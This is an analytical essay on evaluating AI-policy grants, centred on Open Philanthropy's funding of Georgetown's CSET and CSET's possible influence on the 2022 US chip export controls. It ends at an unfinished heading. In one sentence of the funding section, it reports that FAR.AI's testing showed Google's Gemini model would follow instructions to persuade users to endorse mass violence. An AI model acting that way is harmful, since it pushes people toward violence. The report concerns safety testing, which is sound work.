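Doubling the grantee's share of the credit doubles the grant's expected value, while changing the odds that the policy was beneficial from 60:40 to 40:60 turns an expected benefit into an equal expected harm. At even odds, the expected value is zero however much influence the grantee had. An evaluator can therefore spend months establishing that a think tank deserved 10 per cent of the credit rather than 5, and still not know whether the grant did more good than harm.

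Credit still matters when the odds are clearly favourable, because the grant has to do more good than other uses of the money. If the same sum would have done 10 units of good elsewhere, the grantee with 5 per cent of the credit at 60:40 odds has only broken even. If there was an even chance that another donor would have funded the grantee anyway, the 10 units fall to 5, leaving aside how that donor used the money it saved. The figure can shrink further if the policy would have arrived later without the grant. If a policy does good at a steady rate for 20 years and would otherwise have arrived two years later, the grantee can claim about a tenth of the benefit.

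### How carefully funders check

In a newsletter piece later adapted for the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewars argues that effective altruist donors model a grant's effects carefully beforehand but seldom check them later, and that monitoring is most thorough where uncertainty is lowest, as with bed nets. He cites a Future Matters survey in which 13 of 22 major donors, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The survey is small and covers individuals who give from their earnings, so it is weak evidence about institutions with full-time staff. Lewars also runs a firm that sells monitoring advice. However, his example of the 20 recommendations does not depend on the survey.

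Thomas-Walters provides the more systematic evidence, an audit of 17 programmes that train people for AI safety careers, a field that has received at least $70 million. Most prepare researchers, but the list includes the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in Washington policy jobs. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

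Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments on the audit. He thought AI might match human abilities generally within a few years, so a trial that admitted weaker candidates would waste scarce mentors' time, and its results would take another 6 to 18 months. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in great detail several times without publishing its findings, and he expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. He argued that outsiders might do worse at evaluating grantees, because near-term measures can mislead anyone who lacks a detailed grasp of AI safety strategy.

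If Kidd is right about the investigations, the thin public record doesn't show that the largest funder failed to check, but it does prevent anyone else from learning from the results or finding the mistakes. His argument about time is a good objection to a randomised trial, but a weak one to looking back at applicants already accepted or rejected, because, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, that delays no one. It is weaker still for grants made in 2019 or 2021. Organisations can also publish quickly when they want to. ML4Good released an assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder, and credited the audit with prompting the release.

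Funders mostly publish their reasons for making grants and what they expect the grants to achieve. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants worth over $1 million in total. It mentions some earlier results, including a standard format for AI test results that the American government's AI testing centre has adopted. It also credits the research group FAR.AI with showing that Google's Gemini model would comply with instructions to try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut such compliance by more than 50 percentage points. This is promising, but Founders Pledge does not discuss what Google would have done without FAR.AI's work.

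Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, has noticed the problem in neighbouring fields. After a call for proposals from groups that encourage effective giving, it reported that applicants estimated their counterfactual impact in very different ways, and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards. After a later call on careers, the funder, now renamed Coefficient Giving, reported much the same and was again considering such a project.

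Reporting takes up grantees' time. Lewars thinks a sound plan takes about half a day. A commenter who had worked inside such an organisation replied that it usually takes longer even for one funder, and is extremely time-consuming when several funders each want their own indicators. Both agreed that funders should share one set of indicators.

Confidentiality is the better excuse for silence, because an adviser who names the officials it persuaded may not be able to persuade them again. But confidentiality limits what a funder can publish more than what it can find out. The funder can interview officials privately and, without naming them, publish its forecasts, how many came true, and how it checked.

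## Founding a think tank: the 2019 grant to Georgetown's CSET

Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to CSET is easier to check against later events than most policy grants, because the funder published its doubts along with its reasons. Muehlhauser announced the grant in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* on 28 February 2019, the same day Georgetown University announced it. The money would pay for five years of analysis and advice on how new technologies, beginning with AI, affect national and international security.

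### The design

According to Open Philanthropy, CSET had three main goals: to follow important technologies around the world, especially in countries that American policymakers worry about; to write reports and briefings that gave officials practical options; and to prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs. Because of the third goal, losing good people to the government would count as a success.

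Open Philanthropy built the project around one director, Jason Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and had earlier worked for Oxford University and the World Bank. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on AI. Open Philanthropy took confidential references from people in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected him. It also believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, since he had spent years in global health. It thought he combined this interest with government experience "to a unique degree".

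Matheny's founding team came largely from government. William Hannas had been the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at a branch of the CIA that works from public sources. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces. Dewey Murdick, who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, led the data scientists. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy itself before studying Chinese AI in Beijing.

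Georgetown housed the centre in its School of Foreign Service. A university gives a new think tank a familiar name and students to train, but it also has its own lawyers and interests, which mattered later.

### Superiority and security

Open Philanthropy expected governments to come under growing pressure to act on AI, through regulation or large spending decisions. The benefits and risks would depend on details it could not foresee, so it wanted officials in Washington to have good advice when they had to act. This is the argument for policy capacity described earlier.

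Open Philanthropy also agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national-security officials often care too much about technological superiority. A country with the best technology can still suffer from accidents and from what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but not in any single part. Danzig saw the First World War as an emergent consequence of the way countries had adapted to new technology. In AI, the funder feared arms races, and crises in which each side is tempted to strike first because it might lose its weapons by waiting. Trying only to stay ahead could make such dangers much worse. Open Philanthropy had paid to publicise Danzig's report, so its agreement with him is not independent support for his view.

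The weak point in this case was CSET's audience of policymakers. CSET's *Funding Policy* explains that its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from gaps that staff notice. Officials who fear falling behind China will tend to ask about China, and a think tank that wants their trust has to answer those questions.

In 2023, one of CSET's five lines of research covered the failures and safety of AI systems, while two others covered American competitiveness and how countries such as China acquire technology. In 2025, its researchers Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick warned in *Foreign Policy* that the United States might lose its superiority and face a better-armed Chinese military unless it changed its policies. But a report by Bresnick the year before had described serious technical obstacles to China's military AI, which gives officials a reason to be less alarmed.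 CSET also published a series on AI safety, and in 2023 it held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced systems. The funder got a better-informed debate about the technology. It is much harder to say whether officials now worry less about their lead and more about accidents, because CSET's annual reports count briefings and citations, not changes in officials' views.

Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" but recorded four reservations, in a text that CSET's staff reviewed before publication:

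- The case depended heavily on Matheny.
- Nobody might yet know enough about advanced AI to give useful advice.
- CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on regulation that was premature and harmful.
- Like any new organisation, CSET would probably meet difficulties that no one had anticipated.

### Matheny leaves, and the funder gives more

Open Philanthropy wrote that if Matheny left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET and whether it still agreed with the centre's plans. He left just over two years into the five-year grant. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) dates his work in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He led its policy on technology and national security, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. RAND, a large research institute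 that advises the government, made him its president from 5 July 2022 (RAND, 2022), and he still held that post in April 2026.

Murdick took over at CSET, and the funder's support grew.

| Date of award | Amount | Term | Director of CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Jason Matheny |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | Jason Matheny |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | Dewey Murdick |
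| Total | $101,920,000 | | |

CSET's own figures differ slightly from the funder's. CSET announced the new money as a $42 million increase that took its total funds for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. No combination of the funder's grants gives exactly $42 million. The August award alone is about $3 million less, and the two 2021 awards together are about $5 million more. The Washington Examiner puts Open Philanthropy's support at $97 million, which equals the founding grant plus CSET's $42 million.

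The funder's total of $101.9 million is the best figure because it comes from separate records of each award. It also fits the donor list in which CSET (2023) placed Open Philanthropy at more than $100 million, whereas a total of $97 million would not. The funding averages about $14.6 million a year over the seven calendar years from 2019 to 2025.

*Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, Good Ventures' public notice of the award that followed the funder's reconsideration, describes the money as general support, particularly for work on security and AI, and does not discuss the change of director. The decision is easy to defend because Murdick had been on the founding team and had much the same background in government as Matheny, and CSET had shown that it could recruit staff and publish. By the time Murdick left in 2025, he had led the centre for about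 twice as long as Matheny, its founder.

A less flattering explanation is also possible: Open Philanthropy had little choice but to renew. CSET's donor list for 2023 gives ranges instead of exact sums. If every other donor gave the top of its range, Open Philanthropy had supplied about 82 per cent of all donations since the founding; if they all gave the bottom, it had supplied about 95 per cent. Refusing to renew would have meant closing most of what it had just built. A funder that promises to reconsider its support when a leader leaves should therefore ask at the outset who else could keep the organisation running.

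Matheny's move also helped meet the goal of preparing people for important policy jobs, but CSET deserves only part of the credit. He had been a senior official before the grant, and a new administration might well have hired him wherever he worked. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who ran CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, is a stronger example, because it is less clear that he would have joined the administration without his CSET connections. Matheny, his former boss at CSET, brought him into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it, an arrangement Republicans later criticized.

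### Reports, data and people

By the time of the 2021 increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. At the end of 2023, it counted 63 full-time staff and more than 250 reports. It reported giving over 300 briefings and eight testimonies that year, including appearances before House and Senate committees. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists over 80 pieces of analysis for 2024.

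The centre differed most from older think tanks in its data work. Murdick's team collected nearly 60 datasets on scientific papers, companies, workers and other parts of the technology industry, and programmers turned some of them into free public tools. The Map of Science groups research papers by subject, so users can see which fields are growing and where the work is done. The Supply Chain Explorer shows how companies in different countries contribute to making advanced chips. AGORA, released in December 2024, collects laws, regulations and standards on AI from around the world.

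CSET also translated documents, mostly from Chinese, for its own analysts and for anyone else who asked. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 and put 192 of them online, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and Russia's national AI strategy. Translation is among the safest things a funder unsure about policy can pay for, because officials need to know what the Chinese government has written whether they want to cooperate with China or contain it.

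The centre also funded technical research through a grant programme. One recipient, the non-profit OpenMined, helped Anthropic and the British government run a test in 2024 that let outsiders examine a private AI model without exposing the company's secrets. A count of reports would leave out small, practical safety projects like this one.

By 2021, former CSET staff were working at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, in Congress, and elsewhere in the government. CSET did not say how many there were or what they had achieved. Their jobs show that the government valued people with CSET's training, which was an aim of the grant, but some of them had worked in government before joining CSET.

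### What policymakers did with the work

Citations in official documents are the simplest evidence that somebody used CSET's work. CSET reports that the Biden White House's 2023 update to its strategic plan for AI research referred directly to work by CSET analyst Ali Crawford on prize competitions, in which the government offers a reward for solving a problem instead of paying for research in advance. In May of that year the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, cited CSET heavily in its first annual report and highlighted CSET's recommendations on immigration. Both documents are public, so anyone can check the references. But an advisory committee does not make policy, and White House officials may have wanted prize competitions already.

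CSET's work on American investment in Chinese AI is an example closer to an actual decision. In a February 2023 report, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and argued that the government needed more detailed data on these investments. Later that year President Biden signed an executive order on investment abroad. CSET wrote that the order "ultimately reflected some of the same policies" that the report recommended. That caution is appropriate because officials were already debating restrictions when the report came out, and they may have taken ideas from it or reached them on their own.

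CSET made a stronger claim about its influence on the Department of Homeland Security. The department decides which university degrees count as scientific or technical, and that affects how long foreign graduates may stay and work in the United States. CSET analysed these designations with several immigration policy organisations, which share any credit, and wrote in its report for 2024 that the analysis had "helped shape" the department's policies.

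In all these cases officials either used CSET's work or adopted something similar. But the accounts come from CSET, and none of them shows that the government would have decided differently, or later, without that work. CSET has also claimed that its early research on chip supply chains helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and that it informed thinking on chip export controls. The claim about export controls needs a separate and longer examination.

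### Was it too early?

Open Philanthropy's worry that policy advice would be premature looks mostly mistaken. Within about two and a half years, the White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had all cited CSET. The commission's citation is the least surprising, since Matheny was a member.

The centre avoided the problem partly by choosing subjects that it could study at the time. Much of CSET's most widely used work dealt with facts an analyst could find out, such as who made chip-manufacturing equipment, where AI researchers had trained and which companies sold to the Chinese army. Nobody in 2019 could say much with confidence about how a very advanced AI system would behave. The funder had worried about advice on "speculative and poorly understood" risks, and CSET's early record on those is thinner.

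CSET can point to one clear case of foresight. In May 2021 it published research on how language models could write disinformation, which it describes as an 18-month head start on ChatGPT's release. That lead was useful only if someone acted on the research, and the White House briefing on the subject that CSET lists among its highlights took place in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out. CSET staff may have briefed officials earlier without announcing it.

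Early analysis could also mislead. CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, found that they saw talented people as their main resource, and used this to dispute the belief that only more computing power would bring further progress. It also reported that growth in the computing power behind AI models was slowing. Companies have since spent far more on chips and data centres. The survey may have described researchers' opinions correctly, but an official who concluded from these findings that chips were becoming less important would have prepared badly.

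The fear of premature regulation has not come true in the form the funder described. CSET attributed the surge of political interest in 2023 to ChatGPT, which would have alarmed legislators even if CSET had not existed. By then its staff favoured some government action. Murdick testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 on what Congress could do immediately about the risks of AI. The following year, CSET's governance team showed how agencies could use their existing legal powers instead of waiting for comprehensive federal regulation. In 2025 three of its analysts opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that the ban would hold back innovation and endanger national security.

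Open Philanthropy may have worried about the wrong danger. It was concerned that CSET's attention to security would lead to regulation of AI at home, and wrote less about how that attention might affect relations between the United States and China. The policies for which CSET has claimed the most influence are subsidies for American chip factories and limits on trade and investment with China, which governments adopted well before any broad law on AI safety. These policies may slow China's progress and buy time, or they may deepen the arms race that Open Philanthropy feared.

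### A dispute over a Chinese company

In 2024 CSET ran into trouble that a funder could hardly have predicted in detail. Anna Puglisi, a senior fellow there, wrote a report on BGI, a Chinese genomics company. She had left CSET by the time the report came out in May, and BGI threatened her with legal action. In testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that September, Puglisi (2024) complained that Georgetown had refused to indemnify her, meaning to cover her costs if the company sued. National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats* (2024) explained that indemnity could include paying for her own lawyer, since a university's lawyers may have different interests from its employees.

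Puglisi also described "scathing opposition" to the paper inside CSET, although it had passed review by five people and a fact check. She thought the internal objections were remarkably similar to those of the companies' lawyers. That resemblance proves little, because colleagues and lawyers looking for weaknesses in the same paper may well find the same ones. Murdick answered that CSET had reviewed the report carefully, had found nothing to contradict it, and stood behind her research. BGI had not sued as of February 2025, according to *Chinese Companies Use Legal Threats to Halt Foreign Research* (2025).

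Even if no lawsuit follows, an analyst who sees a colleague left to face a company's lawyers may choose a safer subject. This was a serious risk for a centre that earns much of its reputation by naming Chinese companies. A funder could have dealt with it in 2019 by asking the university to agree in writing to defend researchers, including former ones, over work that had passed review.

### CSET without its main funder

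Open Philanthropy's money was due to last until about 2025. At the end of 2023, Murdick wrote that CSET would look for a wider range of donors. The list of 2025 gifts in its latest annual report, CSET (2026), does not include Open Philanthropy under its old name or its new one. The largest donors that year were Google's charitable arm and an individual, Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett Foundation were among four donors that gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

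These ranges add up to a minimum of about $2.4 million, while Open Philanthropy's grants had averaged $14.6 million a year. The actual total may be several times the minimum because the top range has no upper limit, and CSET may also have had earlier money left to spend. But the foundation grants on record are much smaller than the founding grant. In 2019, the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million over two years for the cybersecurity programme, and in 2024 it gave $275,000 for one year.

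Several of the new donors have a commercial interest in the policies that CSET studies. Nvidia, which designs chips subject to export controls, gave less than $15,000 in 2025. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $100,000. An advisory board that CSET set up that October includes an executive who sells Anthropic's products to the government. Gifts of this size are unlikely to determine CSET's conclusions, and staff must declare their conflicts of interest. Still, CSET once had enough money to ignore short-term demands and now has more people to please. In 2021, Murdick praised Open Philanthropy's funding for letting researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to quick results.

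The centre has become somewhat smaller. CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people in July 2026, including seven affiliates or fellows based elsewhere. The other 49 were about a fifth fewer than the full-time staff of 2023. CSET was still hiring that September, when it advertised for someone to lead its research on AI in national security.

Toner, who had since served on OpenAI's board, replaced Murdick as interim director on 2 September 2025 and had become the permanent director by August 2026. She began with a strategy review that set four priorities: the American and Chinese technology industries, responsible use of AI by the armed forces and other security agencies, a data project on scientific progress called ATLAS, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. The last is closest to the funder's original concerns. In 2025 CSET had already held a private workshop on AI systems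 that do AI research, a subject it thought policymakers hardly discussed even though insiders discussed it constantly.

CSET's political position has been mixed since President Trump returned to office in 2025. It has kept its access to Republicans in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a 2025 CSET conference on China's military use of AI. The conference drew on a study of nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts, and CSET says the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Toner testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025 and to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

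CSET has both advised and criticised the Trump administration. Owen Daniels, its associate director of analysis, told the BBC that parts of Trump's AI Action Plan looked promising and matched earlier CSET recommendations, but that the hard part would be carrying them out. CSET also answered the administration's request for advice on skilled immigration, and says its work directly informed the Pentagon's AI policies. In August 2026, however, Bresnick argued in *Barron's* that the country's "dizzying" AI strategy was helping China. CSET staff moved straight into senior White House posts under Biden, but the centre's account of 2025 lists no comparable appointment under Trump.

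## Did CSET's research shape the 2022 chip export controls?

The largest policy effect claimed for the early bets is CSET's influence on the controls the United States imposed on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. CSET says only that it informed officials' thinking, while a hostile magazine has credited CSET and its allies with far more. CSET's research probably helped officials design the rules on chipmaking equipment. There is much less reason to think it inspired the ban on selling China the best AI chips, because CSET had advised against a ban that broad.

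### What the rules restricted

The Commerce Department licenses sensitive exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS restricted chips, the equipment for making them, and the work of Americans who help make them.

The chip rule covered processors that combine great computing power with fast connections to other chips. Companies need both when they link thousands of chips to train a large AI model. China could still buy powerful chips for single machines such as game consoles, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anyone selling a restricted chip to a buyer in China needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS also used its "foreign direct product rule", which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American tools or software, so companies in other countries could not supply the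 restricted chips instead.

BIS restricted chipmaking equipment according to the generation of chip it would be used to make. Engineers label generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, denser chips. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS set the threshold for processors at 16 or 14 nm, with similar thresholds for memory chips. Lic
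ence applications would face a presumption of denial if the equipment was going to a Chinese-owned factory that made such chips, and BIS would decide case by case if a foreign multinational owned the factory. BIS also restricted parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own equipment.

American citizens and green-card holders could no longer help advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. This mattered because chipmaking machines need constant attention from the suppliers' engineers. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that companies had to suspend some activities in China immediately.

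### CSET's papers and people

CSET had argued for this general kind of control for more than two years before the 2022 rules. In February 2020 Carrick Flynn, who had earlier worked at GovAI, published a CSET brief calling for tighter controls on chip technology. That September Matheny, then CSET's director, urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the equipment needed to make advanced chips.

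Saif Khan, a research fellow, made the fullest case in two reports published in January 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* identified where the United States and its allies had most leverage, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended how to use it. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps spread across many countries. For some steps, only companies in the United States and allied countries can supply the machines, materials or software. Khan called these supplies chokepoints. Without them, Chinese factories could make only older chips, so China would keep importing advanced ones, and the exporting countries could decide which Chinese buyers to refuse.

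Khan compared several possible cut-offs. With a cut-off at 16 nm, the best chips China could still make itself would cost about five times as much for the same work as the then-leading 5 nm chips, and equipment makers would risk only about $1.1 billion of their projected 2021 sales in China. With a cut-off at 28 nm, China's chips would cost 13 times as much, but equipment makers would risk $7.5 billion in sales.

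Later in 2021 Muehlhauser, who worked for CSET's funder, listed the work among the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative about AI governance.

Matheny and Khan joined the government soon after these papers appeared. Matheny went to the White House in March 2021, the same month Khan testified to the Senate in favour of chip controls. In April Khan became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), where he worked on semiconductors and AI, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile by IFP, the think tank he later joined. Tarun Chhabra, who led the NSC's technology directorate, had co-written a CSET paper on alliances and AI. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued much as Khan had that America and its allies should control chipmaking technology for as long as China could not produce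 its own.

Khan's career is better evidence than Matheny's that the grant had an effect. Khan had earlier worked as an intellectual property lawyer for technology companies, according to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory where he later held a post. CSET probably made him the chip-policy specialist the White House hired. Matheny was already a senior official before CSET existed, and he left the White House more than three months before BIS issued the rules. No public document shows what advice either man gave on the rules.

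### Advice and outcome compared

If CSET's papers guided the rules, the rules should resemble them in ways that other explanations do not predict. The table compares Khan's recommendations with what BIS did.

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | The rules, October 2022 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese-owned factories | Presume denial | Presumed denial | Close |
| Cut-off for processors | 28 or 16 nm would work best over time | 16 or 14 nm | Close |
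| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing ones on conditions, restrict new ones | Case by case | Partial |
| Servicing of Chinese machines | Stop it by controlling technical data | Required licences for Americans' work | Same aim, stronger method |
| Foreign engineers working in America | Keep restrictions light | Exempted them from the new licence requirement | Close |
| Other producing countries | Act together | Acted alone, after consulting allies | Poor |
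| AI chips | Monitor sales, refuse dangerous users, allow civilian use | Presumed denial for buyers throughout China | Poor |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Control them sparingly, if allies won't cooperate | Controlled all advanced AI chips | Partial |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No such measure on BIS's list | None |

The equipment rules look much like Khan's proposal. But the shared 16 nm line is weaker evidence of CSET's influence than it seems, because manufacturers generally switched from flat to three-dimensional transistors at that point. BIS defined its cut-off by that switch, and engineers could have chosen the same line without reading CSET's papers.

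The rules on AI chips went against Khan's strategy. He wanted to deny China the means of making advanced chips so that it would keep buying them, giving the sellers leverage and income. BIS stopped sales to China of the best AI chips as well as chipmaking equipment. Khan had written that governments should broadly allow exports for peaceful commercial uses, and that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. The rules were narrower than the controls he feared, and by September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was the world's most valuable company.

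The United States also acted before its allies, while Khan had thought that the producing countries should control equipment together or not at all. His preferred target was the lithography machines that print circuits on advanced chips, which are made in the Netherlands and Japan, not the United States. Both countries tightened their own controls in 2023. Khan did allow for the United States acting alone on AI chips, but through monitoring and narrow controls rather than a ban on nearly every Chinese buyer.

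He may have changed his mind after joining the NSC, or lost the argument there. Either way, the ban on AI chips is poor evidence that CSET's published research was influential.

### Pressure from elsewhere

Officials had already tried most of the methods in the 2022 rules. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. CSIS attributes the Biden administration's decision to stop trying to separate military from civilian buyers to such failures. That decision is the rules' largest departure from CSET's advice.

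Bown (2021), a trade economist's account of the chip shortage, dates a sudden change in American trade policy to 2018, when the Trump administration began to act on national security concerns. In May 2019 the administration restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with American equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC complied, which showed that the method worked. In December 2020 the administration restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and set a presumption of denial for equipment needed to make chips at 10 nm or below. The administration had therefore combined a threshold with a presumption of denial a month before Khan's reports appeared, although only for one company. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, compared the 2022 rules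 with the Huawei measures but called the new rules far wider.

The new doctrine came from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals. On 16 September 2022, Sullivan said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. The following month, BIS told a public briefing that the controls reflected his remarks, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he recalled that the administration had created the technology directorate from nothing and that he had made it his responsibility to keep up with chip controls. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said the first Trump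 administration had started the restrictions and the Biden administration had built them into a full strategy.

Sullivan could ask people other than CSET's alumni about chips. Thomas Krueger advised the president and the national security adviser on export controls from 2020 to 2022, and Just Security's *Thomas Krueger* lists policy on AI and semiconductor exports among his main achievements. Other think tanks also had plans. ITIF (2020), from a technology-policy institute, proposed that allied nations cooperate on protecting chip technology, four months before Khan's reports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also urged the government to keep control of chokepoints and slow China's progress.

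Congress was receptive to tighter controls. The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), published six months before the rules, found support in both parties for strengthening technology controls at least somewhat. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Republicans welcomed Biden's rules and wanted more.

BIS gave its reasons in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The background section describes China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons, military planning and surveillance. It cites an American intelligence assessment and earlier restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, but no think tank. Agencies seldom credit think tanks in regulations, so the omission proves little. It is more telling that none of the reasons concerns AI accidents or loss of control over AI, the dangers that had brought Open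 Philanthropy into the field.

### Jacobin's accusation

The socialist magazine Jacobin accused the network around CSET of playing a much larger role. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis wrote that public documents showed that longtermists were "key players" in the decision. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) repeated the accusation.

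Davis was right about much of the sequence. People connected with longtermism had called for chip controls in papers and testimony, and some of them then worked in the offices that dealt with the subject. That deserved more attention than it had received. But the evidence that they caused the decision is thin:

- Davis cites the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included Matheny, and its advice to stay at least two generations ahead of China. Sullivan abandoned that kind of policy three weeks before the rules came out. Davis also dates the advice to 2019, although the commission gave it in its final report of March 2021.
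- He treats Eric Schmidt, the commission's chairman, as part of the longtermist network. Commenters in *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that worrying about AI does not make someone a longtermist.
- He counts Kevin Wolf among CSET's advocates. Wolf joined CSET only in February 2022, after running export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, so his views on the subject owed little to the grant.
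- He argues that the rule's warnings about supercomputers and nuclear weapons could have come from a CSET paper. They could as easily have come from the Pentagon.

Davis does not discuss the points on which BIS went against Khan's advice. His conclusion is also weaker than his headline. He wrote that if longtermists had not produced the policy, it at least bore "the stamp of their enthusiastic approval and close monitoring", but they could have approved of the policy and monitored it without causing it.

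### How much credit CSET deserves

The United States would very likely have tightened its chip controls in the early 2020s without CSET. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, Congress was willing, and BIS had tested its methods on Huawei and SMIC. CSET more likely influenced the design and timing of the equipment rules. Designing them required knowing which machines Chinese factories could not replace, which countries made them, and where a cut-off would hurt China most and American companies least. Khan had answered those questions publicly, then worked in the White House for a year and a half before the rules appeared. Other experts could have done the same work, but perhaps more slowly.

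Any figure would be a guess, but a reasonable one is that CSET made equipment rules like these five or ten percentage points more likely to exist by late 2022. Showing that CSET was decisive would require evidence that nobody has published, such as an early draft of the rules that follows Khan's scheme, or an official with no ties to CSET who remembers colleagues using the research to settle an argument. An evaluator could still look for such evidence, since many of the officials involved have left the government.

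### A lead, and what to do with it

Influencing the controls counts in the grant's favour only if the controls did good. The funder wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and people who share that goal disagree about whether the controls helped.

One argument for the controls is that a country with a comfortable lead can be more cautious. If American companies are only just ahead, any pause to test a dangerous system may let a Chinese rival overtake them. Another is that chips are the easiest part of AI to govern, because they are physical objects that officials can count and only a few companies make the best ones. Khan's report included a proposal to record who bought advanced AI chips, so that governments could cut off developers whose carelessness might start "a race to the bottom" on safety. The 2022 rules gave officials a legal definition of such chips and a licensing system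 for them, although BIS used both against one country rather than against careless developers in general.

The controls seem to have kept China behind in making chips. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the leaders. Chris McGuire argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, recorded after he left the government in 2025, that Huawei could not catch Nvidia. McGuire had helped to run technology policy at Biden's NSC, so he was defending his own side's work. Both judgements are about the chips China can make and leave out any it can obtain elsewhere.

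Smuggling has narrowed the difference. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for CNAS that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the committee through which Western countries limited exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom failed to keep key technologies from Moscow, and China is better than the Soviet Union was at acquiring them.

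Chinese AI models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a model that reasoned nearly as well as the best American ones. It had trained the underlying system on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had given slower connections to keep them just within the 2022 limits. BIS closed that loophole in October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the original rules were easy to design around, but it is weaker evidence of how China would do without American chips. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

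By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best American ones. That lead allows a pause of months at most, and it reduces risk only if someone uses it to proceed more cautiously. In September 2026, experts were still debating in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) whether that was possible.

Using the lead in this way was not part of the doctrine behind the controls. Sullivan aimed for the largest possible lead, which is close to the preoccupation with superiority that worried Open Philanthropy when it made its first grant to CSET. If CSET helped bring about the controls, the grant's most important effect may have been to advance a way of thinking that Open Philanthropy hoped to change.

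### China's response

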